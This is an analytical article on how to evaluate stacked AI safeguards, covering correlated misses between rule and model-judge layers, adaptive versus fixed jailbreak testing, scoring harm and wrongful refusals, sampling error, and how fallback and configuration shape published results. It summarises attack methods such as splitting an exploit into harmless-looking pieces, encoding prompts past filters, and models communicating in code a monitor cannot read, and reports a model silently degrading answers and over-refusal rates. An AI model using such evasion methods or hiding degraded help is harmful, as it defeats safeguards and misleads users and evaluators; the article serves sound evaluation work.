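In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) compared five safeguards that decide whether an AI agent may carry out a proposed action, such as deleting a database. One was a set of 174 rules that search the text of the action for suspicious patterns. The other four were general-purpose chat models instructed to act as judges. Yang tested the safeguards on 1,119 actions, 560 of which should have been blocked.

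Two of the judges, Anthropic's Claude Haiku and Claude Opus, each missed 10.5% of the 560 actions. If their failures were independent, 1.1% of the actions would have got past both, but 5.2% did. The rules missed 13.4%, and 1.3% of the actions got past both the rules and Opus, close to the 1.4% expected if their failures were independent. Of the 59 actions that Opus missed, Haiku also missed 29 (49%), while the rules missed 7 (12%).

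Yang tested judges from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Anthropic, and the two judges in every pair tended to miss the same actions. Choosing judges from different companies did little to reduce this overlap.

To compare pairs with different miss rates, Yang calculates how many independent layers would do as well as the real ones:

n = ln(joint miss rate) ÷ ln(g)

Here g is the geometric mean of the layers' separate miss rates, which for two layers is the square root of their product. By this measure, Haiku and Opus were worth about 1.3 independent layers, the rules and Opus about 2.1, the two LlamaFirewall safeguards about 1.7, and the three layers of the invented system 2.1. When layers have different miss rates, the lowest possible value is above 1. For LlamaFirewall it is about 1.4, so the result of 1.7 is only about 0.3 above the minimum.

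A layer's own miss rate did not reliably show how many actions it would catch that other layers had missed. For each group of three judges, Yang counted how many of the actions the group missed were caught by the fourth judge, and how many by the rules. When referring an action to a human counted as a miss, the rules and the average judge had similar miss rates, 13.9% and 13.3%, but across the four groups the rules caught 86 of the missed actions and the fourth judge caught 22. When a referral counted as a catch, the rules caught 31 and the fourth judge 21. Which count applies depends on whether the product has people available to review referrals.

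Yang also added rules for cloud services, which lowered the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%. The combined systems still missed exactly the same actions as before, because the judges had already caught all the actions that the rule layer no longer missed. Testing the rules alone would have shown the improvement, but not that it made no difference to the whole system.

These results don't prove that the rules and the judges fail independently. Yang detected no correlation between them, but the test had so few joint misses that it could have overlooked a moderate one. The developers had also tuned or patched the rules using two of the three collections of actions in the test. On the third, which covered unfamiliar subjects such as cloud security, the rules missed 53%. Even a fully independent layer with that miss rate lets through about half of what the other layer misses. On a separate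 set of risky computer scripts from another research team, the misses of the rules and judges were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence.

It is also unclear why the judges so often missed the same actions. Yang estimated that between 32% and 62% of the excess joint misses came from some actions being hard for every judge. The estimate depended on the layers used to measure difficulty and on how referrals were counted. The rest could come from similarities in how chat models work, or from differences in difficulty that the measure did not capture.

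### Fixed test sets and attackers who adapt

The LlamaFirewall test and Yang's experiment both used attacks and actions prepared in advance, and nobody changed them after a safeguard stopped them. A fixed test set is useful for comparing configurations because each one is tested on the same requests, and it is the simplest way to measure conditional failure rates. But the results apply only to requests like those in the set, and a real attacker can look for different kinds.

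Repeated attempts can succeed against a low miss rate, even if the attacker learns nothing from the failures. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of getting through, someone who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99^100). An attacker who learns from each block can do better. Account bans may stop the attacker early, but laboratory tests of the filters usually don't include bans.

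Attackers can also create overlap between the layers' failures that the fixed test set didn't show. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* notes that a capable model may understand a language or code that a weaker monitoring model does not. If the attacker and the model use it to communicate, the input and output filters may both miss harmful content. Filters that failed independently on the fixed test set could still fail together almost every time against this attack. Yang warns that even a pair of safeguards with a score near two layers may offer little protection against an attacker who looks for actions that both miss.

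Testers often save time by developing attacks against a weaker configuration and reusing them on a stronger one, which makes the stronger one look safer than it is. Suppose testers spend a week attacking an aligned model and collect 100 prompts that make it give harmful answers. They then send the same prompts to the model with an output filter, and only 5 produce a harmful answer that reaches them. The attack success rate on the aligned model is 100% because the testers kept only the prompts that worked on it. The rate on the filtered model is 5%, but the testers didn't design those prompts to get past a filter. With another week, they might have learned to disguise the answers from the filter and found many more successful attacks.

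The drop from 100% to 5% shows how well the filter stops attacks by people who don't know it is there, such as users who copy old jailbreaks from the internet. It is a much weaker measure of how well the filter stops attackers who can see that something is blocking them and change their approach. *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2026) found that ready-made attacks succeeded 0% of the time against a layered safeguard pipeline, while an adaptive attack succeeded 71% of the time.

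A fair comparison therefore lets testers adapt their attacks to each configuration and gives them the same resources for each. Suppose testers need an average of 5 hours to jailbreak an aligned model and 20 hours to jailbreak the same model with filters. If the chance of success is the same in every hour, 10 hours of work has an 86% chance of success against the first and 39% against the second. If testers spend 10 hours on the first but only 2 on the second, the chances are 86% and 10%. The filters then appear to lower the chance of success by 76 percentage points instead of 47, so more than a third of the apparent reduction comes from the unequal effort.

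Besides equal hours, testers need the same number of attempts, the same computing power and the same information about the safeguards for each configuration. Their skill and the order of testing also affect the results. A team that has just broken the aligned model has an advantage against the filtered version because it knows the model's weaknesses. Developers can use separate teams of similar ability, or have some teams begin with the weaker configuration and others with the stronger.

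### Measuring the effort an attack takes

Success rates are of little use for comparing how hard configurations are to attack when skilled attackers eventually break all of them. The UK AI Security Institute has found a universal jailbreak (one that works on a wide range of harmful requests) for every system it has tested, so it also measures how long an expert takes to find the first one.

In one comparison, the institute attacked two leading AI systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025, trying to get answers to requests related to biological weapons. An expert took 10 minutes to find and use a publicly known weakness in the first system, while the second required a new attack that took more than 7 hours. The attacks worked about equally well once found, so a test that recorded only success rates would not have shown the roughly fortyfold difference in effort.

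The comparison can't show how much each layer contributed. The two systems used different models, and developers had been improving several safeguards at once, including refusal training, monitoring and how quickly they fixed known jailbreaks. To measure one layer this way, testers would have to attack the same model with and without that layer.

The time needed to find a jailbreak also depends on the kind of request and who makes it. The institute found that the same model could be much easier to jailbreak for requests outside biology, because developers often design their strongest filters for biological misuse. It expects novices to need far longer than its experts to develop a comparable attack. But a novice who obtains a finished jailbreak can skip most of the work, so a long search time offers less protection if attackers share their methods and the developer is slow to respond.

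The time from a single search is weak evidence, because luck can make one search much shorter than another. Having several testers attack each configuration and reporting all their times would be more informative. If a tester runs out of time without success, evaluators should record the result as, for example, "more than 40 hours" and keep it in the comparison. Leaving out unsuccessful searches would make the strongest configurations look easier to break than they are, because only the quickest searches would remain.

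## Scoring the comparison: harm, wrongful refusals and sampling error

Testers have to decide what counts as a failure before they can fill in a cell of the configuration matrix. Two teams can read the same transcripts and disagree about whether a layer helped if one counts every answer that isn't a refusal as a failure and the other counts only answers that would help someone do harm.

### What counts as a failure

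If no layer refuses or blocks a harmful request, the user gets an answer. It may be harmless (general safety advice, for example), harmful but of no practical use, or harmful and useful, meaning accurate and detailed enough to help someone do damage.

In a hypothetical example, a developer adds a line to the system prompt telling the model to offer safe general information instead of refusing outright. Testers send the same 1,000 harmful requests with and without the added line.

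| Outcome, per 1,000 harmful requests | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal or block | 700 | 400 |
| Harmless answer | 0 | 450 |
| Harmful answer of no practical use | 200 | 30 |
| Useful harmful answer | 100 | 120 |

If testers count every response except a refusal or block as a failure, the instruction raises the failure rate from 30% to 60%. If they count only harmful answers, it lowers the rate from 30% to 15%. If they count only harmful answers that are useful, it raises the rate from 10% to 12%. A developer worried about offensive text would keep the instruction, and one worried about weapons would remove it. Refusals and blocks share a row here because both deny the user an answer, but testers should log them separately.

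Judging whether an answer is useful takes more work than spotting a refusal. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a study of Anthropic's filters, compared attackers' answers with those of a helpful-only model. For each question, a language model listed the details that often appeared in the helpful-only answers, and a grading model counted how many of them appeared in the attacker's answer. An attack succeeded if its answer scored at least half as high as the average helpful-only answer.

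The cut-off makes a large difference. Sharma and colleagues ran a contest with ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Nine of the 113 submitted jailbreaks passed the half-detail mark on more than six questions, but none passed on more than five when answers had to match the helpful-only model's detail. Some participants raised their scores by asking for very long answers, which contain more of the listed details. Others reworded questions until they were nearly harmless. The researchers believe many high-scoring answers were much less helpful than those of the helpful-only model.

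Anthropic later ran a public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons. The *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) lists the average scores for each question. Across the eight, successful jailbreaks averaged 4.8 points and helpful-only answers 7.0, so the jailbroken answers contained about 70% as much of the expected detail. Some of this gap arose because participants moved on to the next question once they reached the passing score, which averaged 4.4.

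Jailbreaks can also make a model less competent. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, gave Claude Opus 4 difficult science questions using two attacks that disguise the request and the answer. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and 49% with the other. A success rate that counts the two attacks equally does not reflect the difference in how much they would help an attacker.

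Some harmful text can get through even when a filter blocks an answer. During the contest, a software fault let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the output filter flagged an answer, and one report looked like a universal jailbreak until the researchers found the fault. In their tests on stored jailbreaks, Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as stopped if the filter flagged it at any point while the model was writing. They note that this may underestimate the attacks' success rate.

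### Text matching and a model judge

The easiest way to count refusals is to search the answers for stock phrases. *Isolating LLM Alignment from Regex* shows how much the result can depend on the counting method. Its author, Alexandre Maiorano, defined six configurations of a test application.

| Configuration | Input filter | Other controls | What answers the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | None | None | A simple program that echoes the request |
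| L1 | Nine text patterns | None | The same program |
| L2 | None | Limits on length and request rate | The same program |
| L3 | Nine text patterns | The same limits, tool permissions and removal of leaked credentials | The same program |
| L4 | Nine text patterns | The same limits and removal of leaked credentials | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| L5 | None | As in L4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |

L4 and L5 differ only in the nine text patterns, which look for familiar jailbreak wording such as commands to ignore earlier instructions. Comparing them would show what the patterns add to the model's own refusals. But Maiorano ran only L0 and L5 on the new prompts, and compared them to see what alignment adds over having no defences. L0 is a weak baseline for this because it only echoes requests, so it can't refuse or give a harmful answer of its own.

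The test began with 45 prompts, called "probes" in the paper. Seven came from an earlier study, 25 used encoding or other disguises to avoid the nine patterns, and 13 asked for something harmful in ordinary language. Gemini wrote five paraphrases of each prompt. Across five runs, the text search found no refusals or blocks among 1,430 results, so alignment appeared to add nothing.

Maiorano also reworded the 25 disguised probes with PAIR, a method in which an attacking model repeatedly revises a prompt based on the target's answers. A Gemini judge scored between 56% and 100% of the 125 additional results as blocked, depending on the attack category. Maiorano concludes that Gemini was refusing in words that the text search missed.

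That may be right, but the two methods scored different prompts.

| Scoring method | Original probes and paraphrases | Prompts reworded with PAIR |
|---|---|---|
| Text search | 0% blocked | No published result |
| Model judge | No published result | 56–100% blocked |

The difference between 0% and 56–100% could come from the scoring method, the rewording or both. PAIR tends to add explicit jailbreak framing, which may provoke refusals. Applying both scoring methods to both sets of prompts would separate the two effects. Maiorano doesn't report how often the methods agreed, and acknowledges that a Gemini judge may favour Gemini's answers.

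The confidence intervals are also too narrow, because they are calculated as if every paraphrase and repeat were an independent trial. The category for attacks that use up computing resources had only three probes. The published upper limit of 4% for its block rate corresponds to 90 independent trials (three probes, each in six wordings, with each wording run five times). If only the three probes are counted as independent, the same formula gives an upper limit of 56%. The judge's figure of 100% for this category corresponds to five trials, apparently all from one probe.

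All the L5 results come from one model, and Maiorano works for the company that runs the testing platform. The study gives good reason to distrust text matching but no reliable estimate of what alignment contributes.

### Errors by the judge

A model judge makes mistakes too, and they can make a filter look much less effective than it is. Suppose 10% of requests get a harmful answer without a filter and 1% do with one. A judge that flags 90% of harmful answers and 2% of all other responses would report rates of 10.8% and 2.9%. The filter cuts the true rate tenfold, but the reported rate falls less than fourfold because most of the 2.9% is false alarms.

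Testers can correct for this by having people label a sample of the results to estimate the judge's two error rates:

true rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

For the filtered system, this gives (0.0288 − 0.02) ÷ (0.90 − 0.02), or 1%. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Feng and colleagues on calibrating a judge in this kind of situation, where a developer wants to certify that a failure rate is below some limit.

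The correction fails if the judge's error rates differ between configurations. An attacker who disguises an answer to get it past an output filter may also hide it from the judge, which would make the filter look more effective than it is. To reduce this risk, Sharma and colleagues used a language model to turn disguised answers into plain English before grading them.

Judge models can also refuse to grade. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post about the research and the public challenge, reports that the grading model declined to grade about 1% of submissions, and 10% for one question. Anthropic estimates that 0.26% of all submissions would have had a different outcome on a second grading. An error of that size matters little if 10% of attacks succeed, but a great deal if only 0.5% do.

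### Constitutional Classifiers with the filters on and off

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are filters trained on examples that a language model generates from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. The original version has an input filter and an output filter.

To see what each component added, Sharma and colleagues took a sample of prompts from their contest and ran it on several configurations.

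| Configuration | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Helpful-only model | About 16% |
| Aligned model | About 14% |
| Aligned model with input filter | 2% |
| Aligned model with both filters | 0.5% |

Even the helpful-only model gave harmful answers to just 16% or so of the prompts. The researchers think this is because participants had changed the meaning of the questions to get around the safeguards, so the model's answers lacked the details the grader was looking for. The drop from 16% to 14% with alignment is poor evidence that alignment does little, because participants wrote these prompts to defeat a system that already included it.

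The researchers then built an improved version aimed at chemical weapons and tested it on machine-generated jailbreaks.

| Measure | Filters off | Filters on |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 86% | 4.4% |
| Refusals in 5,000 real conversations | Baseline | 0.38 percentage points higher |
| Computing cost | Baseline | 23.7% higher |

Attacks on an aligned model without filters succeeded 14% of the time in one test and 86% in the other. Much of the difference probably comes from how the researchers chose the prompts. For the second test, they discarded prompts that failed to get a harmful answer from a helpful-only model, while the contest sample used in the first test included many such prompts. The two tests also used different questions and grading rules. The fall from 86% to 4.4% with filters is good evidence that the filters stop these attacks, but 86% is not a general measure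 of how easy the model is to jailbreak.

Measuring refusals of ordinary traffic showed that the earlier filters used in the contest were impractical to deploy. They held up well against jailbreaks but refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai. Filters built with the improved method to cover the contest's wider range of weapons refused about 1.74%. The lower figure of 0.38 points is for filters that cover only chemical weapons.

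### The successor's results

Cunningham and colleagues compared an implementation of the original design with three newer ones. They defined a high-risk vulnerability as an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the target questions, which usually numbered eight.

| System | Computing cost relative to the original design | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Refusals on real traffic |
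|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One filter that reads the request and answer together | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| A small filter that passes suspicious cases to a larger one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Production version | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The production version first screens every exchange with a probe, a very small classifier that reads the main model's internal activity. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to a larger filter, and the system combined both scores to decide what to flag. Anthropic's post *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that the system would add about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

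The saving in compute is clear, but the evidence of greater robustness is weaker. One vulnerability in 198,000 attempts is a rate of about 0.005 per thousand, compared with 0.019 for the original design. If attempts were independent, a single discovery would be compatible with any true rate from about 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand, which includes the original design's rate. Attempts by the same person aren't independent, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. The two systems also protected different Claude models, and the questions and rewards changed between rounds. Stronger evidence is that about 1,700 hours of testing on the production version produced no jailbreak that answered all eight questions in sufficient detail.

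The size of the drop in refusals depends on the baseline. Anthropic describes the new rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the 0.38% in the 2025 study. The drop is about 32% when measured from the original design's 0.073% in the table. The production version refused slightly more traffic than the two systems immediately before it.

### Wrongful refusals

A refusal rate on real traffic is only an approximate measure of over-refusal. Cunningham and colleagues ran the production version in observation-only mode for a month and reported that it would have refused 0.05% of all queries. Anthropic's post describes that 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, although some of the flagged queries may have been real attacks. To measure over-refusal, someone would have to read a sample of the flagged queries and decide which were harmless.

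An average over all traffic also hides the effect on the people a filter affects most. At a refusal rate of 0.05%, a service with a million requests a day would refuse 500. If most of those requests came from chemists and biologists, some of these users could find the product unusable. Sharma and colleagues found that the increase in refusals was more noticeable for chemistry questions than for general traffic.

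Training a filter to stop more attacks can also make it wrongly block more harmless requests. Anthropic retrained a filter on variations of jailbreaks from the first half of its contest data and tested it on the second half. The attack success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%, but the rate of wrongful blocks on a set of advanced biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic expects that adding more examples of harmless biology to the training data could offset this increase.

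Developers can make almost any filter stop more attacks by lowering the score at which it blocks. A fair comparison between filters therefore holds the rate of wrongful refusals constant. In several comparisons, Cunningham and colleagues set each filter to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations. Sharma and colleagues set upper limits on wrongful refusals for three groups of prompts, then chose the settings that caught the most jailbreaks within those limits.

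### Tuning guardrails on 50 prompts

Testers can score many configurations on several outcomes. *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models* (Abdulkadir, 2025) did this with a fixed model, Mistral-7B-Instruct. Four safety instructions in the system prompt could each be on or off, and an output filter had three settings, which gave 48 configurations. Abdulkadir ran each one on 50 requests for malware, 50 jailbreaks and 50 benign prompts, and measured the time per answer. A classifier labeled which answers were harmful.

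| Safety instructions | Filter | Malware requests that succeeded | Jailbreaks that succeeded | Benign prompts with an answer flagged as harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Off | 48% | 98% | 42% |
| None | Blocks at a score of 0.5 | 44% | 90% | 22% |
| None | Blocks at a score of 0.8 | 38% | 90% | 32% |
| All four | Off | 50% | 96% | 32% |
| All four | Blocks at a score of 0.5 | 40% | 90% | 22% |
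| Three of the four | Blocks at a score of 0.5 | 42% | 90% | 16% |

No row is best in every column, so the choice depends on how much weight you give each outcome. The filter added about 0.1 seconds to answers that took roughly 8 seconds.

The classifier that judged the answers was also the filter, so any harmful answer it missed would count as a success for the guardrails. It also produced some implausible results. The filter set to 0.5 replaced every answer scoring at least 0.5 with a standard refusal, yet the classifier still judged 90% of jailbreaks successful. If the cut-off for judging was also 0.5, the only answers it could still classify as harmful were the standard refusals, which is possible because it scores the user's prompt together with the answer. Abdulkadir doesn't state the cut-off for judging, so this explanation is uncertain.

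The last column shows how often the classifier labelled the final answer to a benign prompt as harmful. Abdulkadir uses this rate as a proxy for over-refusal, but it doesn't measure over-refusal, because a system that politely refused every benign prompt might score 0%. To measure over-refusal, testers would have to count the benign prompts that the model refused or the filter blocked.

The samples are also small. The apparent improvement from 48% to 38% on malware requests is a difference of five prompts out of 50. Given the same answers, the filter set to 0.5 blocks everything the filter set to 0.8 does and more, although Abdulkadir calls the 0.5 filter "mild" and the 0.8 filter "strict". The 0.8 filter's better malware result is therefore probably due to random variation in the answers.

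Abdulkadir also used Optuna, a program that searches for good settings without trying all of them, and found some about as good as the best in the grid. The search tried 24 settings on ten prompts of each kind, then retested the best five on all 50 of each kind. This took 1,470 prompts, compared with 7,200 for the full grid. The method looks useful, but the differences between settings here were small and the judge was unreliable.

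### Sampling error

A system can have a failure rate above zero even if a test finds no failures. If a system fails on a share p of requests, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. With 300 trials, this chance is still 5% when p is about 1%, so testers who see no failures can rule out rates above roughly 1% with 95% confidence. This upper limit is approximately 3 ÷ n, so lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000 trials without a failure.

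When two configurations receive the same prompts, testers can learn more by comparing the results prompt by prompt. Suppose a system fails on 50 of 1,000 prompts without a new layer and on 35 with it.

| | Fails with the layer | Succeeds with the layer |
|---|---|---|
| Fails without the layer | 30 | 20 |
| Succeeds without the layer | 5 | 945 |

The failure rates are 5% and 3.5%. If we treat the results as two separate samples, the standard error of the difference is about 0.9 percentage points. The 1.5-point difference therefore has a z-score of about 1.7, below the usual threshold of 1.96 for statistical significance.

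McNemar's test, a paired test, excludes the 975 prompts with the same result in both configurations. The layer fixed 20 failures and introduced 5. If it made no difference, the 25 changes should split about evenly between fixes and new failures. The z-score is (20 − 5) ÷ √25, or 3.0, which is strong evidence that the layer helps. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends reporting these question-by-question differences with their standard errors whenever researchers compare models.

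Pairing also changes the interpretation of the rise in refusals with Constitutional Classifiers. Anthropic says the increase of 0.38 percentage points was not statistically significant, based on separate error bars for the two configurations. But in 5,000 conversations, that increase is 19 extra refusals. If both configurations processed the same conversations and the filters only added refusals, the filters caused all 19. The rate of added refusals in other traffic would still be uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.24% to 0.59%.

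Some of the difference between configurations comes from randomness in the model's answers. *evalci* (2026) notes that two runs of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. Testers can measure this randomness by running one configuration twice, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* does in its null test. They can reduce it by averaging several answers to each prompt. According to *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), combining averaging with pairing, which compares configurations on the same prompts, can reveal differences several times smaller in controlled experiments. When attackers adapt to each configuration, the prompts no longer match, so testers have to compare attackers or attack sessions instead.

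Similar prompts cause another problem because they tend to succeed or fail together. If a test has groups of m similar prompts and ρ is the correlation between results within a group, the effective sample size is:

number of prompts ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

If a test has 1,000 prompts made from 100 questions in ten wordings each, and results for wordings of the same question have a correlation of 0.5, it gives as much information as about 180 independent prompts. If all wordings of a question get the same result, 300 prompts made from 30 questions give as much information as 30 independent prompts. Seeing no failures would then rule out only failure rates above 9.5%, whereas with 300 independent prompts it would rule out rates above 1%.

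Clustering can also make the strong paired result misleading. If 16 of the 20 fixed failures were rewordings of one question and all the other changes involved different questions, the layer would have fixed failures on five questions and introduced failures on five others. To account for clustering, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing whole questions at random, with all their wordings. It cites a finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small, which means the correct errors would be about 1.7 to 2.5 times as large. According to *evalci*, accounting for repeated answers to the same question can more than triple the standard error.

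A large configuration matrix will usually contain some differences that look significant by chance. With 40 independent comparisons and no real differences, a 5% threshold produces two false positives on average, and the chance of at least one is 87%. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, in this case lowering it to 0.125%. The paired result above would no longer count as significant, since the exact probability of a split at least that uneven is about 0.4%. Testers can avoid such a strict threshold by choosing one or two main comparisons before they see the results.

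Maiorano did not make this correction but argues that a threshold of 0.5% for ten comparisons would not change the conclusions. But the probability for the category with five judged results is about 0.8%, so that difference would no longer be significant.

Choosing the best configuration from a grid creates the same problem. If all 48 of Abdulkadir's configurations had a true malware success rate of 46% and their results were independent, the lowest measured rate would probably be around 30% by chance. The shared prompts make the spread somewhat smaller, but the chosen configuration's measured rate would still tend to be lower than its true rate. Testing that configuration on new prompts gives a fairer estimate.

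## Which configuration users meet and which one a published result describes

A precise test result can still mislead customers if it describes a configuration they can't use. This can easily happen with Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, because Anthropic releases the same model under both names. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 came out in June 2026, and Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 followed in September. Anyone can use Fable, which has extra filters for high-risk subjects, while vetted customers get Mythos with some of those filters relaxed. Business customers can also use Mythos 5.1 indirectly through Claude Security, which scans their code for vulnerabilities.

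### The configurations behind Anthropic's results

Anthropic used several configurations to test the September pair.

| Tests | Configuration | Whose use it resembles most |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Mythos 5.1, and an earlier helpful-only version for several tests | No customer's |
| Writing software exploits | Mythos 5.1 on the API, filters off | Customers vetted for security work |
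| Strength of the cybersecurity filters | Fable 5.1, filters on | Ordinary users |
| Harmful and sensitive requests | The shared model, filters off, with and without a system prompt | Ordinary users, minus the filters |
| Malicious coding requests | The shared model with the system prompt of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, filters off | Claude Code users, minus the filters |
| Online influence campaigns | Helpful-only version | No customer's |
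| Prompt injection | Fable 5.1 with fallback, with and without extra protections | Ordinary users, when the extra protections are on |
| Alignment | Mostly Mythos 5.1, plus a smaller test with filters on | Varies |

The model's name alone is not enough to identify the configuration. Where Anthropic distinguishes between "Mythos 5.1" and "Fable 5.1" in its tests of harmful requests, the first means the API without a system prompt and the second means the consumer app with one. Neither has filters. In one of the alignment tests, however, "Mythos 5.1" has every filter except the cybersecurity ones.

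Scores can also be far from what a customer would experience. The helpful-only version scored 29.5 out of 32 at running a simulated voter-suppression campaign, but the versions with full safety training refused the task.

Fable users also learn little from the exploit scores, because their exploit requests mostly go to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic therefore concludes that Fable 5.1 performs almost identically to Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks, and reports no separate scores for Fable 5.1. That conclusion holds only for tasks that the filters block. Anthropic now lets all users look for vulnerabilities in source code, so Fable 5.1 can do this work itself and may do it better than Opus 4.8 would.

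Anthropic tested the cybersecurity filters as ordinary users encounter them. The filters got the maximum score on a test of how many harmful examples they flag. They also blocked significantly less defensive coding work than Fable 5's filters, though more than those of Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Each model ran with its own filters, so these results compare the products rather than the models alone.

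Trajectory Labs, an outside tester, then tried to get around Fable 5.1's filters and reproduce exploits for known vulnerabilities. It spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests. It never got a working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, but in four sessions it got one by splitting the task into harmless-looking pieces and having a weaker model supply the critical steps. Testing one product on its own can't show what an attacker could achieve by combining it with another.

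### The effect of the system prompt

Anthropic's tests on the API without a system prompt and on Claude.ai with one are close to a matched comparison, because both use the same weights with the production filters off. The table compares Fable 5.1's single-request results with those of three other models. The benign requests covered sensitive subjects that the model should be willing to discuss.

| Model | Harmless responses to harmful requests, API | Same, Claude.ai | Refusals of benign requests, API | Same, Claude.ai |
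|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% | 0.01% | 0.59% |

Of the four models, Fable 5.1 gave the largest number of harmful responses on the API but was almost tied for the smallest number on Claude.ai. Someone choosing a model could reach opposite conclusions from the two columns. The prompt also has a small drawback, since every model refused more benign requests on Claude.ai.

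Most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 on the API came from questions about illegal drugs. Fable 5.1 tended to refuse the explicit request and then give related practical details. In one case it declined to name an injection dose but explained how to make an injection safer. Anthropic's grading is deliberately strict and counts many such answers as failures even when they discourage drug use.

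The prompt made a larger difference in some long conversations. In simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm, Fable 5.1 behaved appropriately throughout in 60% of cases on the API and 94% on Claude.ai, with margins of error of 14 and 7 percentage points. In conversations about child safety, the figure was 84% on the API and 100% on Claude.ai. In conversations about elections, it was 90% on the API and 88% on Claude.ai, a difference well within the margin of error.

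Some of the improvement on self-harm may not carry over to new conversations. Before launch, Anthropic added instructions to the prompt to correct weaknesses its reviewers had found in this area, so the prompt may suit these tests unusually well.

Companies that build products on the API write their own system prompts, so neither column describes what their users get. A company that leaves out safety instructions might get results closer to the 60%. Anthropic encourages them to add comparable safeguards.

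### How fallback changes a measurement

When fallback is on, a test of Fable measures a mixture of models. Fallback is automatic in Anthropic's apps but optional on the API, so the same questions can all get answers in the app but produce many blanks on the API if fallback is off.

Anthropic's developer guide *Refusals and fallback* explains that after a conversation falls back to another model, the API can send its later turns straight to that model for about an hour. This could distort a test, because if a tester asks one flagged question followed by nine harmless ones, the fallback model might answer all ten. The later answers don't contain the usual marker of a switch, so the tester has to check which model produced each one.

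Sometimes two models write a single answer. If a filter stops Fable while its answer is appearing on the user's screen, the fallback model continues from the text already shown. If the customer has asked to receive the answer all at once, the fallback model starts over without seeing Fable's text.

If the fallback model is overloaded or has reached its usage limit, the API returns the refusal instead. A tester who sends thousands of requests at once could therefore record refusals that an ordinary customer would rarely see.

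Outside evaluators handled these switches in different ways when they tested Fable 5. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, some tried to score the model alone and others scored the product, including its refusals and fallbacks. They couldn't test Mythos 5 because Anthropic had not released it publicly.

Artificial Analysis, which publishes comparisons of AI models, included the fallback answers in its scores. About 8% of the tasks in its main index fell back to Opus 4.8. Vals AI, another evaluation company, published one set of scores with fallback answers included and another that counted every refusal as a failure. On its overall index, the two scores were 75.14% and 74.92%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, they were 93.18% and 55.56%, which put Fable 5 in 2nd and 94th place respectively.

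These scores can be broken down. If f is the share of questions that go to the fallback model, then:

score with fallback = (1 − f) × accuracy of the main model + f × accuracy of the fallback model

Counting refusals as failures removes the last term. If both GPQA scores came from the same answers, Opus 4.8 correctly answered about 38% of all the questions (93.18 − 55.56). If it was right on 90% of the questions it received, it received about 42% of the full set, and Fable 5 answered about 95% of the rest correctly. "Fable 5's accuracy on GPQA" could then mean 56%, 93% or 95%. App users would get close to 93%, and API customers without fallback would get 56%.

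The 95% covers only the questions that the filters let through, which may be easier or harder than the others. A fair comparison with another company's model has to use the same questions for both. Agents' Last Exam, which tests AI agents on long tasks, made such a comparison. On the tasks that Fable 5 handled entirely by itself, it completed 22.8% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed 23.8%. On all tasks, including those that Opus 4.8 took over, the figures were 22.0% and 24.0%.

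It is unclear how often Fable 5 fell back in that test. The Batch reports that Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks and that the pass rate on diverted tasks was 17.6%. But a combined pass rate of 22.0% would require only about 15% of tasks to be diverted, so the published figures may be based on different ways of counting refusals, diversions or tasks.

An evaluator can tell which model gave each answer only if the switch between models is visible. At launch, Fable 5 had a safeguard that weakened its help with developing advanced language models without notifying the user. Evaluators would have recorded the weakened answers as Fable 5's full capability. After widespread criticism, Anthropic apologised and replaced the hidden safeguard with a visible fallback. The software developer Simon Willison welcomed the change but thought Anthropic should not refuse these requests at all.

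### Prompt injection with and without probes

Anthropic's prompt-injection tests include some of its clearest matched comparisons. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 with and without probes, which here are small classifiers that check what an agent retrieves for hidden instructions before the model acts on it. The cybersecurity filters, biology filters and fallback stayed on in both cases.

| Setting | Successful attempts without probes | Successful attempts with probes | Requests or sessions that fell back |
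|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier attacker | 9.26% | 2.05% | 95% |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 56.87% | 12.80% | About 64% |
| Controlling a computer screen | 0.07% | 0.07% | 10% |
| Using a web browser | 2.64% | 0%, with an extra filter on actions | 16% |

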